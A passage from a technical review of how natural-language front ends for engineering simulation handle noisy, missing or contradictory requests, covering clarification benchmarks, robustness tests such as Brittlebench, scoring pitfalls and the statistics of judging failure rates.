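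Liu and colleagues report that irrelevant data made no significant difference in an early trial, and that scores declined only after they added data closer in meaning to the right data. This is the most relevant finding for the four kinds of surplus. They give no figures for the early trial, but its result agrees with those on look-alike text in *Lost in the Noise*.

Other results in NLData2Opt fit this account less well. Averaged over all models and methods, slightly more answers were exactly correct with irrelevant data than without it (25% against 22% when the numbers were in tables). The scores of weaker models are also hard to trust. On NLP4LP problems with all numbers in the text, GPT-4o mini scored 0.82 on a 15% sample and 0.01 on the full set, although Liu and colleagues describe the two runs as consistent. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored zero on all three sets in this format, the simplest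 one, which looks more like trouble with the solver's language than a failure to understand the problems. Claude Opus 4.6's results on the full benchmark are therefore the best evidence, though they cover textbook-style planning problems with irrelevant data generated by a language model.

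## Missing and contradictory information

If the user omits the height, a building of any height fits the request, but if the user gives two different heights, no building fits. A front end should return the same building model as for a clean request when the only fault is a misspelling. If it returns that model when the height is missing or contradictory, the height is a guess.

### A floor area that doesn't fit

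Suppose a user wants the yearly lighting energy of a single-storey rectangular building and gives a floor area of 600 m², a length of 30 m and a width of 25 m. Length times width is 750 m², so at least one of the three values is wrong.

A validator can find the conflict with one line of ordinary code. For an area $A$, a length $L$ and a width $W$, it computes the relative mismatch

$$\frac{|A - LW|}{LW} = \frac{|600 - 750|}{750} = 0.20$$

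and flags the request if the result exceeds a tolerance. The tolerance can't be zero, because people round numbers and measure areas in different ways. With walls 0.3 m thick, a building that measures 30 by 25 m on the outside has 29.4 × 24.4 ≈ 717 m² of floor inside, about 4% less than 750. A tolerance of 5% would accept that difference and still catch the 600. *A Constrained Natural-Language Interface for Variational Multi-Physics Finite Element Simulations in FEniCS* (2026) describes a front end whose validator checks for physical consistency.

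The check can't identify which value is wrong, because correcting any one of the three restores the equation. The area and length are as good a pair to trust as the length and width, and they imply a width of 20 m. The lighting figures below are based on an assumed 10 W/m² for 3,000 hours a year, and the wall areas are based on an assumed height of 3.5 m.

| Value dropped | Resulting building | Floor area | Outside wall | Lighting energy per year |
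|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 30 by 25 m | 750 m² | 385 m² | 22,500 kWh |
| Width | 30 by 20 m | 600 m² | 350 m² | 18,000 kWh |
| Length | 24 by 25 m | 600 m² | 343 m² | 18,000 kWh |

Dropping the area gives 25% more lighting energy than dropping the length or the width. Whether the length or the width is wrong makes no difference to the lighting energy and only a 2% difference to the outside wall. The useful question to ask this user is therefore whether the floor area is 600 or 750 m².

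If a prompt describes a rectangular floor as 30 m long and 25 m wide with an area of 600 m², the tool needs more information to identify the wrong value without asking the user. A stated perimeter of 110 m would agree with the length and width and point to the area as the mistake, while a perimeter of 100 m would point to the width. The number of mistyped digits is weaker evidence. Typing a width of 20 as 25 takes one wrong digit, while typing a length of 24 as 30 or an area of 750 as 600 takes two. But the user may not have mistyped anything. The 600 m² could be the area of the heated rooms only, or a value left over from an earlier design.

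A request can also contain too little information. If it gives the area and the length, the front end can calculate the width, so nothing is missing. If it gives only an area of 600 m², the shape could be 30 by 20 m, 60 by 10 m or any number of others. A front end that only looks for empty slots would treat both requests as incomplete.

### When to guess, ask or stop

A front end has four basic responses to such a request:

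| Response | When it is defensible | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Assume a default | One value is standard, or the result hardly depends on it, and the user can see the assumption | The user never reads the assumption |
| Pick one of the conflicting values | A known rule ranks them, such as a newer drawing over an older one | The front end drops the value that the user meant |
| Ask | The choice changes the result and someone is there to answer | The questions are too many or too vague |
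| Refuse to run | Nobody can answer, as in an overnight batch, and a wrong result would be costly | The work stops over a trivial gap |

If the simulation is cheap, the front end can also run both versions and show the user 18,000 and 22,500 kWh side by side.

The choice between guessing and asking is a trade-off. If a guess is wrong with probability $q$, a wrong model costs $K$ and a question costs $c$, then asking is worthwhile when $qK > c$, provided that the user knows the answer. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify Before You Draw*, build a similar trade-off into the goal of ProCAD, a front end that turns descriptions of mechanical parts into drawings for computer-aided design (CAD). They define its reward as

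$$R = -D - \lambda C,$$

where $D$ is the geometric error of the finished part, $C$ is the burden of the conversation on the user, and $\lambda$ sets how much error one unit of that burden is worth. A high $\lambda$ makes the front end guess more often.

### Front ends that fill the gaps themselves

Some engineering tools infer missing information instead of asking the user for it. *A Self-Correcting Multi-Agent Framework for Language-Based Physics Simulation and Explanation*, an undated preprint by Park, Moon and Ryu, describes MCP-SIM, a front end for finite element simulations, which divide an object into many small pieces and solve the equations on each. MCP-SIM uses GPT-4o (2024) in several roles. One, the "Input Clarifier", turns a vague request into a full description without asking the user anything. Another writes code for the open-source solver FEniCS, and a third diagnoses failed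 runs. In the paper's supplement, Park and Ryu describe the Input Clarifier's instructions as rules for inferring the geometry, material and boundary conditions. The agent that rewrites failed requests also has instructions to "infer any missing details".

Park and colleagues tested MCP-SIM on 12 tasks, four complete and eight with missing information. GPT-4 solved six in a single attempt. Adding the Input Clarifier raised the count to eight, adding error diagnosis raised it to ten, and the full system with shared memory solved all 12.

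When a request leaves out information, a system can get a perfect score by solving a problem the user did not intend. The hardest request, "simulate crack propagation in a square domain with a central circle", gave no dimensions, material or load. MCP-SIM's published code uses a square with sides of 5 units and a hole with a radius of 1.45. It also cuts two small notches at the edges of the hole, which the request did not include, and sets a stiffness of 2.75 million. If that value is in pascals, the material is closer to soft rubber than to steel. Park and colleagues count the run as a success because it converged and its crack pattern resembled one from an expert's study. A user who wanted a steel plate without notches would have received a convincing simulation of the wrong material and geometry.

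*Agentic Scientific Simulation* (Lie, Møyner and colleagues, 2026) describes a more cautious approach in JutulGPT, a front end for a simulator of fluid flow in underground reservoirs. JutulGPT either asks the user about missing information or fills it in and logs the assumption. In one test with GPT-5.2, the user requested a dome-shaped oil reservoir with seven wells and wanted to be consulted on important decisions. Before writing any code, JutulGPT asked about porosity, fluid properties, well details and the height of the dome, and proposed a default for each, with a reason. The user replaced the proposed constant porosity with one that varied from place to place.

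The log still omitted an important choice. JutulGPT's code called a simulator function that assumes compressible fluids by default, so JutulGPT never treated compressibility as a decision to log. Lie and colleagues then had JutulGPT write a technical report on the finished model and gave only that report to a fresh copy of the system. The copy assumed incompressible fluids, which was consistent with the report. Both simulations ran to the end and passed the simulator's checks, but the flow was visibly different. In the original simulation, water and oil mixed in a patchy pattern, while in the copy's simulation the denser water sank and ran along the bottom of the reservoir.

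People fill gaps differently too. Lie and colleagues cite a community exercise on carbon dioxide storage in which 18 teams worked from an unusually detailed problem description. The teams' unreported set-up choices affected the results at least as much as the computational choices they documented. A front end therefore can't avoid making assumptions, but it can list the important ones, including those it inherits from the simulator.

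### What guessing costs in code generation

The engineering tests don't measure how often a guess matches what the user wanted. General programming tests come closer, because each task has a known original and automatic checks. Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025), in *When Prompts Go Wrong*, used two public sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval with 164 tasks and MBPP with 974. They had GPT-4 rewrite each description in three ways:

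- An incomplete version omits an essential detail, such as the word "triangular" in a request for the volume of a triangular prism.
- An ambiguous version allows more than one reading, such as a "three-sided form stretched across a distance" for the same prism.
- A contradictory version adds a requirement that clashes with the rest.

Five researchers with experience in AI for software engineering then reviewed every rewritten description. They rated 85% as something a real user might write and found the intended flaw in 93%. Larbi and colleagues edited the failures by hand, and the reviewers rechecked them until all passed.

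Seven models then wrote code from the original and flawed descriptions. A task counted as solved if the model's single program passed all of the original tests. These are the results for three of the larger models:

| Model | Task set | Original | Incomplete | Ambiguous | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | HumanEval | 73.8% | 45.1% | 34.8% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B (2024) | HumanEval | 86.0% | 61.1% | 56.1% | 8.5% |
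| CodeLlama-34B (2023) | HumanEval | 50.0% | 29.3% | 26.8% | 4.9% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | MBPP | 38.6% | 10.4% | 15.6% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B (2024) | MBPP | 50.3% | 31.2% | 32.8% | 14.7% |
| CodeLlama-34B (2023) | MBPP | 37.1% | 21.7% | 22.6% | 17.7% |

Larbi and colleagues summarise the loss as 20 to 40 percentage points, which is roughly the average for each kind of flaw over both task sets. Individual losses range from 11.6 to 77.5 points. Contradictions in HumanEval caused by far the largest average loss, 61 points across the seven models.

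Most of the failed programs still ran, so in an engineering tool their errors would be silent. On the original HumanEval descriptions, 24% of GPT-4's programs ran but failed a test. The figure rose to 54% with incomplete descriptions, 65% with ambiguous ones and 89% with contradictory ones.

Larbi and colleagues also sorted 3,114 error messages from the largest models. They link incomplete descriptions to structural errors, ambiguous ones to misread data and contradictory ones to inconsistent logic. The evidence is strongest for incomplete descriptions. About 83% of the messages were type errors, which occur when, for example, code receives text where it needs a number. Incomplete descriptions produced 37% of these errors, while the original descriptions produced 22%. The evidence for the link to contradictory descriptions is weak, because the name and value errors that Larbi and colleagues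 associate with them were more common with the original descriptions.

#### Recognising a flawed description

A model has to notice a problem before it can ask about it. Larbi and colleagues gave the seven models a mixture of 300 original and 300 flawed descriptions and asked which were clear. They scored the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient,

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

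Here $TP$ is the number of flawed descriptions the model labelled unclear, and $TN$ is the number of clear descriptions it labelled clear. $FP$ is the number of clear descriptions it labelled unclear, and $FN$ is the number of flawed descriptions it labelled clear. A perfect classifier scores 1, random guessing scores about 0, and a classifier that is always wrong scores −1.

Published scores range from −0.1 to 0.55, but the 0.55 comes from a different task, in which GPT-4 classified the type of flaw in descriptions already known to be unclear. The best score for separating clear from unclear descriptions was 0.47. This corresponds to about 74% correct labels if half the descriptions are clear and both kinds of mistake are equally common. A front end with this accuracy would miss about a quarter of the flawed requests and wrongly flag about a quarter of the good ones.

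Most models detected contradictions more easily than other flaws in prompts, but contradictions led to the worst code. Larbi and colleagues tested detection and coding separately, and the coding test scored only the program, so a model could not raise its score by pointing out a contradiction.

#### Whether the original tests are fair

The original tests may not be a fair standard for the contradictory descriptions. One such description is for a function to "get the n smallest items from a dataset, but return one item only". The original test checks for $n$ items, so a program that follows the last instruction fails whenever $n$ is greater than one. A clarifying question or a refusal also fails, because neither is a working program.

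Some of the "contradictory" descriptions are consistent descriptions of a different task. For example, one HumanEval task is to swap upper- and lower-case letters. In the "contradictory" version, the task is to capitalize all lower-case letters and leave existing capitals unchanged. This has one right answer, but a correct solution fails the original test.

The incomplete descriptions also vary in how much they leave out. "Write a function to get items from a dataset" omits that the user wants the smallest items, so a model could pass the test only by luck or by remembering the published task. "Concatenate list of strings into a single string" is still clear enough to solve. Some rewrites also drop the function's name, which HumanEval's tests use to call it, so even a correct program could fail unless the models received the name separately.

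The scores therefore count a model as wrong both when it misunderstands the prompt and when it follows the altered prompt as written, so they can't show how much of the loss a better model could avoid. They do show how often a tool that never asks for clarification would deliver the wrong program to a user who wanted the original task but described it badly. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current ones, but better coding skill could not recover a requirement that is no longer in the prompt.

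### How often models ask

*SCICONVBENCH* (Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of clarification in engineering subjects. It takes complete problems in fluid mechanics, solid mechanics, materials science and differential equations and introduces up to ten gaps or conflicts into each, giving 1,142 flawed requests. A typical gap is a missing Reynolds number, the quantity that determines whether a flow is smooth or turbulent. An assistant can ask one question per turn for up to 11 turns and then must write the full specification. Claude Sonnet 4.6 plays the user and answers from the original problem, which the assistant cannot see.

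The test measured how the assistants behaved when instructed to look for gaps and contradictions and ask about them. A case counted as resolved through conversation only if the assistant raised every planted problem and ended with the right specification. GPT-5.2 resolved 52.7% of the requests with missing information and 56.0% of those with conflicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) resolved 41.7% and 82.7%, which suggests that an assistant can be good at spotting conflicts and still miss gaps.

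Fluid mechanics was the hardest field for missing information, with a best score of 29.8%. (The abstract gives 52.7% for that field, but according to the discussion this is GPT-5.2's overall score.) The assistants did worst on numerical methods and solver settings, where they reached the right choice for only about 10% to 21% of the planted problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro resolved 86.1% of a set of general ambiguous questions, so a general test of clarification would greatly overstate the performance of an engineering front end.

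In an average of 8.2% of the cases with missing information and 14.7% of those with conflicts, the assistants also reached the right specification without raising every problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) repaired 31.5% of the contradictory requests about differential equations, but in none of these did it discuss every conflict with the user. Larbi and colleagues' method would have counted these repairs as full successes. Somasekharan and colleagues treat them as a risk, because the user can't check an assumption the assistant never mentioned.

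These rates should be read with some caution. Somasekharan and colleagues removed cases that every model solved, which makes the test harder than ordinary requests. The main judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which on 80 cases agreed with human raters 87.5% of the time about final correctness but only 71.2% about whether the issue was resolved through conversation. Other judges led to the same broad conclusions. Every request contained a flaw, so the test didn't measure how often the assistants would question a good one.

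#### Questions the user didn't need

About half of the 2,469 descriptions of mechanical parts in ProCAD's main test were complete. In the rest, GPT-5-mini had removed dimensions or given them conflicting values. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to either ask all its questions in one message or accept the description as it stood. A second fine-tuned model then wrote the drawing code. The researchers scored the questions for "efficiency", which falls if the first model asks about the wrong things or adds redundant questions. They scored the final description for "resolution" of the missing or conflicting dimensions.

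| Model that asks the questions | Efficiency, simulated users | Efficiency, people | Resolution, simulated users | Resolution, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| ProCAD's fine-tuned model (2026) | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.79 |

Clarification reduced the geometric error. With simulated users, the average distance between the surfaces of the generated and intended parts was 7.80 units when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the code directly and 0.63 with ProCAD's two models. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of clarification, because Yuan and colleagues kept only flawed descriptions that had made the error at least ten times larger, and the simulated user always knew the right dimension.

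All three models did worse when people wrote the flawed descriptions and answered the questions. This test used only 100 examples. CAD experts scored it instead of a language model, so the drop may partly reflect stricter marking. The drop also suggests that ProCAD's model had learned the kinds of gap that GPT-5-mini tends to create. Neither version of the test shows how often a model questioned a complete description, because the efficiency score combines needless questions with missed ones.

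Better reasoning may not be enough for a model to ask good clarifying questions. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), a test of clarification before code generation, found that stronger reasoning did not consistently help and that performance fell sharply as descriptions became more ambiguous. Outside engineering simulation, *Asking What Matters* (2026) examined 700 software tasks with missing information and reported that excess questions can waste the user's effort without improving the result. The answers to those questions also add irrelevant text to the prompt, which can cancel out the benefit of useful answers.

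The wording of a question also matters. *ClarifySTL* (2026), which describes a tool that turns written requirements into formal logic, argues that vague questions confuse users and can lead them to give wrong answers. For the building with the inconsistent floor area, "Please clarify the dimensions" might only make the user repeat the same three numbers. A more specific question shows the conflict and needs only a one-word answer: "30 m by 25 m is 750 m², but you gave 600 m². Which area should I use?"

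Designers also have to choose when the interface asks questions. *MarkovSim* (2026), a front end for the commercial finite element program Abaqus, has a language model settle the task with the engineer before any modelling begins, without collecting everything the simulation might need. This keeps the opening conversation short, but a gap found during modelling still needs a later question or a default that the engineer can see.

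## How robustness is tested and why a high score can mislead

The tests described so far used different noise and scoring rules, and very different numbers of prompts. These choices can change a score as much as the front end does, so a robustness figure means little unless they are reported with it.

### Building a test

A robustness test starts with clean requests for which the tester already has the correct engineering model. The tester makes perturbed copies of each request, checks that the perturbations haven't changed which model is correct, runs every version several times and compares each output with the correct model.

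The reference may be wrong. Gerstmayr and colleagues manually reviewed the tasks that the best language models failed in their mechanics test. They concluded that the best model had exposed about as many human errors in the task descriptions and reference models as it had made itself in generating simulation models. Without that review, its error rate might have appeared about twice as high as it was. The review covered only failed tasks, so it would have missed any wrong reference that the models happened to match.

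A test report should also give the strength of the noise. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) publishes the settings for a system that adds noise to existing language-model tests. By default, the system mistypes about half the words, splits or merges about 30% of words, or inserts one to ten spaces after roughly one character in ten. Several of the spelling tests described earlier mistype only 5% or 10% of words, so their scores are not comparable with scores from this system.

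The next step is to check that the perturbed questions still mean the same thing. Romanou and colleagues kept typos out of equations, then had GPT-5 (2025) compare 2,400 perturbed questions with the originals. It found that only five (0.2%) had lost something essential. Three experts also labelled a smaller sample, and their labels matched GPT-5's in 94% of cases, so the true share could be somewhat higher.

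The five failures involved comparisons such as "greater than", small words that link quantities, mathematical notation and scientific constants, all of which are common in engineering requests. Reducing the depth of a 200 mm beam "to 20 mm" makes it 20 mm deep, while reducing it "by 20 mm" makes it 180 mm deep. A perturbation that deletes small words would turn both requests into "reduce depth 20 mm". An engineering test should therefore check every perturbed prompt, not a sample. A short program can at least confirm that all numbers and units are unchanged.

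Noise should also resemble what people type. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems* (Jung, Jeon and Babon-Ayeng, 2026), 85 people discussed a home's energy data with GPT-4o (2024) and chose five ways to reduce the bill. The median prompt length was 16.2 words. EPlus-LLM's full template, with ten numbers and their labels, would hardly fit into a prompt that short. Participants could also send as many messages as they liked, while most tests send one complete request. A more realistic test would spread the dimensions over several short messages and include corrections such as "sorry, make it 4 m". The 16.2-word median is not a norm for building descriptions, though, because the participants were asking for advice and the data were already in the chat.

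Jung and colleagues compared participants with more and less knowledge of AI and of building energy. Only one of 20 measures differed significantly between the groups, the number expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold. They suggest that language models may reduce the advantage of expertise. But each group had only about 20 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, and its results don't justify testing a front end only on prompts written by engineers.

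### Five measures and one example

In a hypothetical test of 100 tasks, each with a clean and a misspelled version, the front end gets 90 tasks right in the clean version and 88 in the misspelled one. Six tasks go from right to wrong and four from wrong to right, so ten results change even though the score drops by only two. Of the other 90 tasks, 84 are right in both versions and six are wrong in both.

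| Measure | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Share of tasks right in the clean version | 90% |
| Accuracy under noise | Share of tasks right in the noisy version | 88% |
| Relative drop | Lost accuracy as a share of clean accuracy | 2/90 = 2.2% |
| Worst case over variants | Share of tasks right in every version | 84% |
| Consistency | Share of tasks with the same verdict in every version | 90% |

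The worst case is the most useful figure for someone who can't predict how users will phrase a request. Testing more versions of a request can lower this figure but never raise it, so it should be reported with the number of versions tested. Some researchers use "worst case" to mean the lowest overall score under any single perturbation. That score would be 88% here, and it doesn't count tasks that failed only under other perturbations. Consistency should be reported with accuracy, since a front end can be consistently wrong.

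Six losses and four gains are no evidence that misspellings lower accuracy on average, because a split at least this uneven would occur in about three out of four such tests if losses and gains were equally likely. Even so, six requests that worked when clean failed when misspelled.

The misspellings may not have caused those failures, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. If two runs of the clean prompts also differ on ten tasks, the test gives no evidence that the misspellings had an effect. The tester therefore has to repeat both the clean and the noisy prompts, and count only the flips beyond the rate at which clean runs differ from each other. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), which tests language models on finite element code, likewise examines consistency across attempts as well as success.

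*POSIX* (2024) proposes an index of prompt sensitivity. It notes that two models with similar scores on standard tests may differ in how much they depend on a prompt's wording, and that users would generally prefer the less sensitive one.

### Separating sensitivity from difficulty

A wrong answer to a noisy prompt may be due to the noise or to a task that the model would have failed anyway. Romanou and colleagues separate the two with a calculation on right and wrong answers. Let $p_i$ be the share of versions of question $i$ that the model answers correctly. If $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its variance splits into two parts:

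$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}_{\text{difficulty}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{mean}\bigl[p_i(1-p_i)\bigr]}_{\text{prompt sensitivity}}.$$

A question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong adds nothing to the second part. Their brittleness score is the second part divided by the total.

In the example of 100 tasks, $p_i$ is 1 for 84 tasks, 0 for six and ½ for ten. The average is 0.89, so the total variance is 0.89 × 0.11 ≈ 0.098. The ten flipped tasks contribute 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025 of this, so the brittleness score is 0.025 / 0.098, or about 26%.

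The brittleness score is easy to misread as a failure rate. Removing the six tasks that the front end always fails raises the score from 26% to 53%, although the front end and its response to misspellings are the same. A high score can therefore mean that a test has few tasks that the model always fails. Romanou and colleagues make a similar point about MMLU, a general-knowledge test where more than half the variance came from the wording. They think many models have reached a similar level on it, which leaves sensitivity to noise as the main difference between them.

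Brittlebench has four groups of perturbations. Word-level changes include typos, missing small words and extra spaces. Padding puts quotation marks, spaces or blank lines around the prompt. Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase, and the last group rewords the question. These are some of the average scores on six multiple-choice tests, without worked examples in the prompt:

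| Version of the question | Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | GPT-5 (2025), minimal reasoning | Qwen3-32B (2025) | Llama 3.1 8B (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.6% | 74.0% | 81.5% | 43.5% |
| Typos | 74.4% | 64.7% | 74.0% | 34.2% |
| Small words deleted | 74.1% | 65.6% | 76.5% | 37.3% |
| Extra spaces | 72.2% | 69.5% | 80.1% | 34.1% |
| Quotation marks around the prompt | 76.8% | 73.2% | 76.9% | 21.9% |
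| Added persona | 77.7% | 70.0% | 81.2% | 28.7% |
| Changed sentence structure | 78.3% | 68.3% | 81.0% | 45.3% |

Typos lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 4.3 percentage points, about as much as deleted words did, while a new sentence structure lowered it by 0.4. Its largest loss, 6.5 points, came from the extra spaces, which resemble damaged text from a scanned document more than anything a person would type. The paper's headline loss of about 21 points comes from Llama 3.1 8B with quotation marks around the prompt, and is half of that model's score on unaltered prompts.

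Wording accounted for roughly half of the calculated variance in most open models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so these shares include any random variation between runs and are upper limits. A single perturbation also changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. An engineer who chooses a model for a front end by its score on clean prompts could therefore pick the wrong one for noisy requests.

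Written reasoning helped only a little. On three word-level perturbations, it reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

The largest drops were on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks. With word-level noise, Llama 3.3 70B (2024) fell from 47.6% to 1.8%, often because it copied the noise into its program. A split variable name such as "numbe r" is enough to stop a Python program from running. HumanEval prompts contain the opening lines of the program, where spacing and spelling matter, and the check on meaning covered only the six multiple-choice tests. The result is therefore a poor measure of how well models understand misspelled English, but it points to a risk for front ends that accept pasted code or input files.

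### When the scoring is at fault

A model can also lose marks when it gives a correct answer in an unexpected form. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from rigid scoring. They ran seven models from 2024 and 2025 on six general tests, each with 12 differently worded sets of instructions. They first scored the answers with conventional rules, such as matching the text or comparing the probabilities the model assigned to each option. Then they had another language model judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

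On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B (2024) under the conventional rules ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the instructions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (Hua and colleagues also give a range of 17 points for the judged scores, but 12 scores with that standard deviation can't differ by more than about 2.5 points, so they probably meant 1.7.) The judge also made the ranking of the four open models much more stable, raising the average correlation between instruction sets from 0.30 to 0.92.

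Rule-based scoring can work as well as a judge if it accepts equivalent answers. On the MATH test, where the scoring program checks whether two expressions are mathematically equal, the rule-based scores were about as stable as the judged ones.

This objection probably applies to part of Brittlebench. Its scoring program accepted a multiple-choice answer only if the model put the letter inside a particular pair of markers. With worked examples in the prompt, quotation marks lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score to 10.7%, well below the 25% or 20% that guessing would give on questions with four or five options. The model was probably failing to return answers in the required form, whether or not it understood the questions.

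Claude Opus 4.5's results support the same conclusion. Its clean accuracy was 78.6% in the main results but 92.0% in the analysis of written reasoning, which left out questions for which the program could not extract an answer. That analysis also gave large tests more weight, so extraction failures may not explain the whole gap. The same three word-level perturbations lowered its accuracy by an average of 5.1 points in the main results and 2.8 in the analysis. The smaller drop still shows some sensitivity, but much of the larger one may have come from the scoring.

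Hua and colleagues tested reworded instructions but no typos, so their results do not refute the findings on misspellings. The two papers mostly agree on rewording, since paraphrases had little effect on most of the models in Brittlebench. The exception was GPT-5, which lost 4.6 to 5.7 points.

In the study by Hua and colleagues, too, average scores stayed steady while individual answers changed. Human markers checked one model's answers to 50 questions from each of the six tests. Only 73% of the questions received the same verdict for all 12 sets of instructions, and the figure fell to 52% for GPQA, the graduate-level science test. Hua and colleagues call this agreement high. At the overall rate, more than a quarter of requests to an engineering tool would succeed or fail depending on how the instructions were worded.

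An engineering test can avoid much of the scoring problem because its answers are mostly numbers. The scoring program should convert units before it compares values, so that 3,500 mm matches 3.5 m, and ignore capitalization in place names. It should also count unreadable answers separately from wrong ones, because a wrong answer could become a silent error.

### What a run of successes proves

Suppose a front end fails on a share $f$ of all prompts. The chance that $n$ independent prompts all succeed is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for $f$ gives

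$$f_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

This is the one-sided 95% upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 such tests would produce a perfect score.

| Successes without a failure | Corresponding test | Upper limit on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | One kind of noise in the EPlus-LLM test | 31% |
| 32 | The whole EPlus-LLM noise test | 8.9% |
| 152 | All EPlus-LLM tests, mostly without noise | 2.0% |
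| 299 | None | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | None | 0.1% |

Eight correct answers to misspelled prompts can't rule out that EPlus-LLM fails on 31% of them, but that figure is an upper limit, not an estimate. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 successes in a row, or 473 prompts if one fails. Jiang's remark that 99% accuracy is no better than 0% for full automation sets a standard that would take thousands of noisy prompts to verify.

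The formula also requires the tester to draw prompts at random from those that users will type. A tester who writes the prompts, or picks them from a narrow set, learns only about prompts of that kind. The limit of 8.9% does not apply to contradictory requests or mistyped numbers if the test was designed to exclude them.

#### Why variants of one template count for less

Variants of one template share most of what could cause a failure, so they are not independent trials, and a second success on a template adds less information than the first. If a front end handles the EPlus-LLM size template correctly, it will probably also handle it with "building", "long" or both misspelled. If it confuses the sill height with the window height, it may do so in every version of the window template.

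A standard correction for samples that come in groups gives a rough idea of the loss. With $n$ trials in groups of $m$, the effective number of independent trials is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes in the same group. The 32 noisy prompts form four groups of eight. If outcomes within a template are unrelated, $\rho$ is 0 and there are 32 effective trials. If they always agree, $\rho$ is 1 and there are only four, which raises the upper limit from 8.9% to 53%. With a correlation of 0.5, there are about seven effective trials and the limit is roughly 34%. Nobody can estimate $\rho$ from a test without failures, so the true strength of the evidence lies somewhere between these figures.

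More typos in the same sentence, or repeated runs at settings that always give the same output, barely improve the estimate. Testers need more independent tasks, with different buildings described in different sentences, preferably by different people. They can account for groups of related tasks by resampling whole groups when they calculate uncertainty. Romanou and colleagues resampled their six multiple-choice tests this way. The resulting 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5's largest word-level loss, 6.5 points, runs from 4.2 to 10.1, which is wide for an experiment with tens of thousands of questions.

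### Four levels of success

"Success" can mean anything from a readable file to a correct physical answer.

| Level | What the test checks | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Valid file | The engineering software accepts the format | The solver may stop |
| Completed run | The solver finishes without an error | The file may describe another problem |
| Every field correct | All values and choices match the reference | The mesh or solver settings may be poor |
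| Physical result correct | The computed quantity matches the reference | The match may be luck |

*Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) makes a similar distinction for a tool that answers what-if questions about data. It separates specifications that produce no output from those that compile but give the wrong output. A test that stops at the first or second level counts these silent errors as successes.

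Mudur, Cui and colleagues (2025) give the starkest example of a misleading score in *FEABench*. They chose 15 problems for COMSOL Multiphysics, a commercial finite element program, and checked by hand that each description was complete and led to a known numerical answer. Their best system, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024), generated 20 candidate programs for each problem, then corrected the best ones over 20 steps using error messages and software documentation. According to the abstract, this strategy "generates executable API calls 88% of the time", but that figure refers to individual lines of code, and the system produced a valid final value for only two of the 15 problems.

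One of the two values was within 10% of the correct answer, but only by accident. The correct temperature was 18.3 °C, and the system returned COMSOL's default of 20 °C. Mudur and colleagues recognise that this did not really solve the problem, so the system solved none of the 15 problems.

A tighter tolerance might still have missed the error. The two temperatures differ by 9.3% in degrees Celsius but by only 0.6% in kelvin (293.15 and 291.45). For temperatures, the tester should set the tolerance in degrees and check that the answer changes when the inputs do.

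Code that runs is a much lower hurdle for newer models, but the gap between running and being right remains. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, tested 220 complete, well-posed requests for MOOSE, an open-source finite element platform. A MOOSE input file lists the terms of the equations it solves, so ordinary code can reconstruct the equations and compare them with those of an expert's file. The comparison gives a score from 0 to 1 that also covers boundary conditions, starting conditions and some coefficients. The models received error messages and could repair their files:

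| Model | Ran | Ran and scored at least 0.85 | Ran but scored below 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | 83.2% | 43.2% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 82.3% | 42.3% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (2026) | 74.1% | 35.0% | 39.1% |

Nearly half of the files that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote and that ran contained physics that differed substantially from the request. Typical errors are a wrong boundary condition, a missing heat source, or a steady calculation where the user wanted one that changes over time.

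Song and colleagues counted a file as running if, for example, no error appeared in the first two seconds, so some of these runs may have failed later. A score of 0.85 also allows a few mistakes, and the comparison can't assess the mesh or values inside complicated material definitions. The middle column may therefore include simulations that aren't fully correct.

A correct specification can still produce a wrong physical result. *A Constrained Natural-Language Interface for Variational Multi-Physics Finite Element Simulations in FEniCS* describes a front end with fixed solver templates, which its developers checked without the language model. For a cantilever that should bend by 19.20 mm according to beam theory, the template gave 13.3 mm with a mesh of 86 elements and 19.21 mm with about 95,000. The beam was specified correctly both times, but the coarse mesh made it seem far too stiff.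 Because the check left out the language model, the good agreement on the fine mesh is not evidence that the front end interprets requests correctly.

Engineers have standard checks for the physical result. *FEM-Bench* (2025), a test of finite element coding, lists several:

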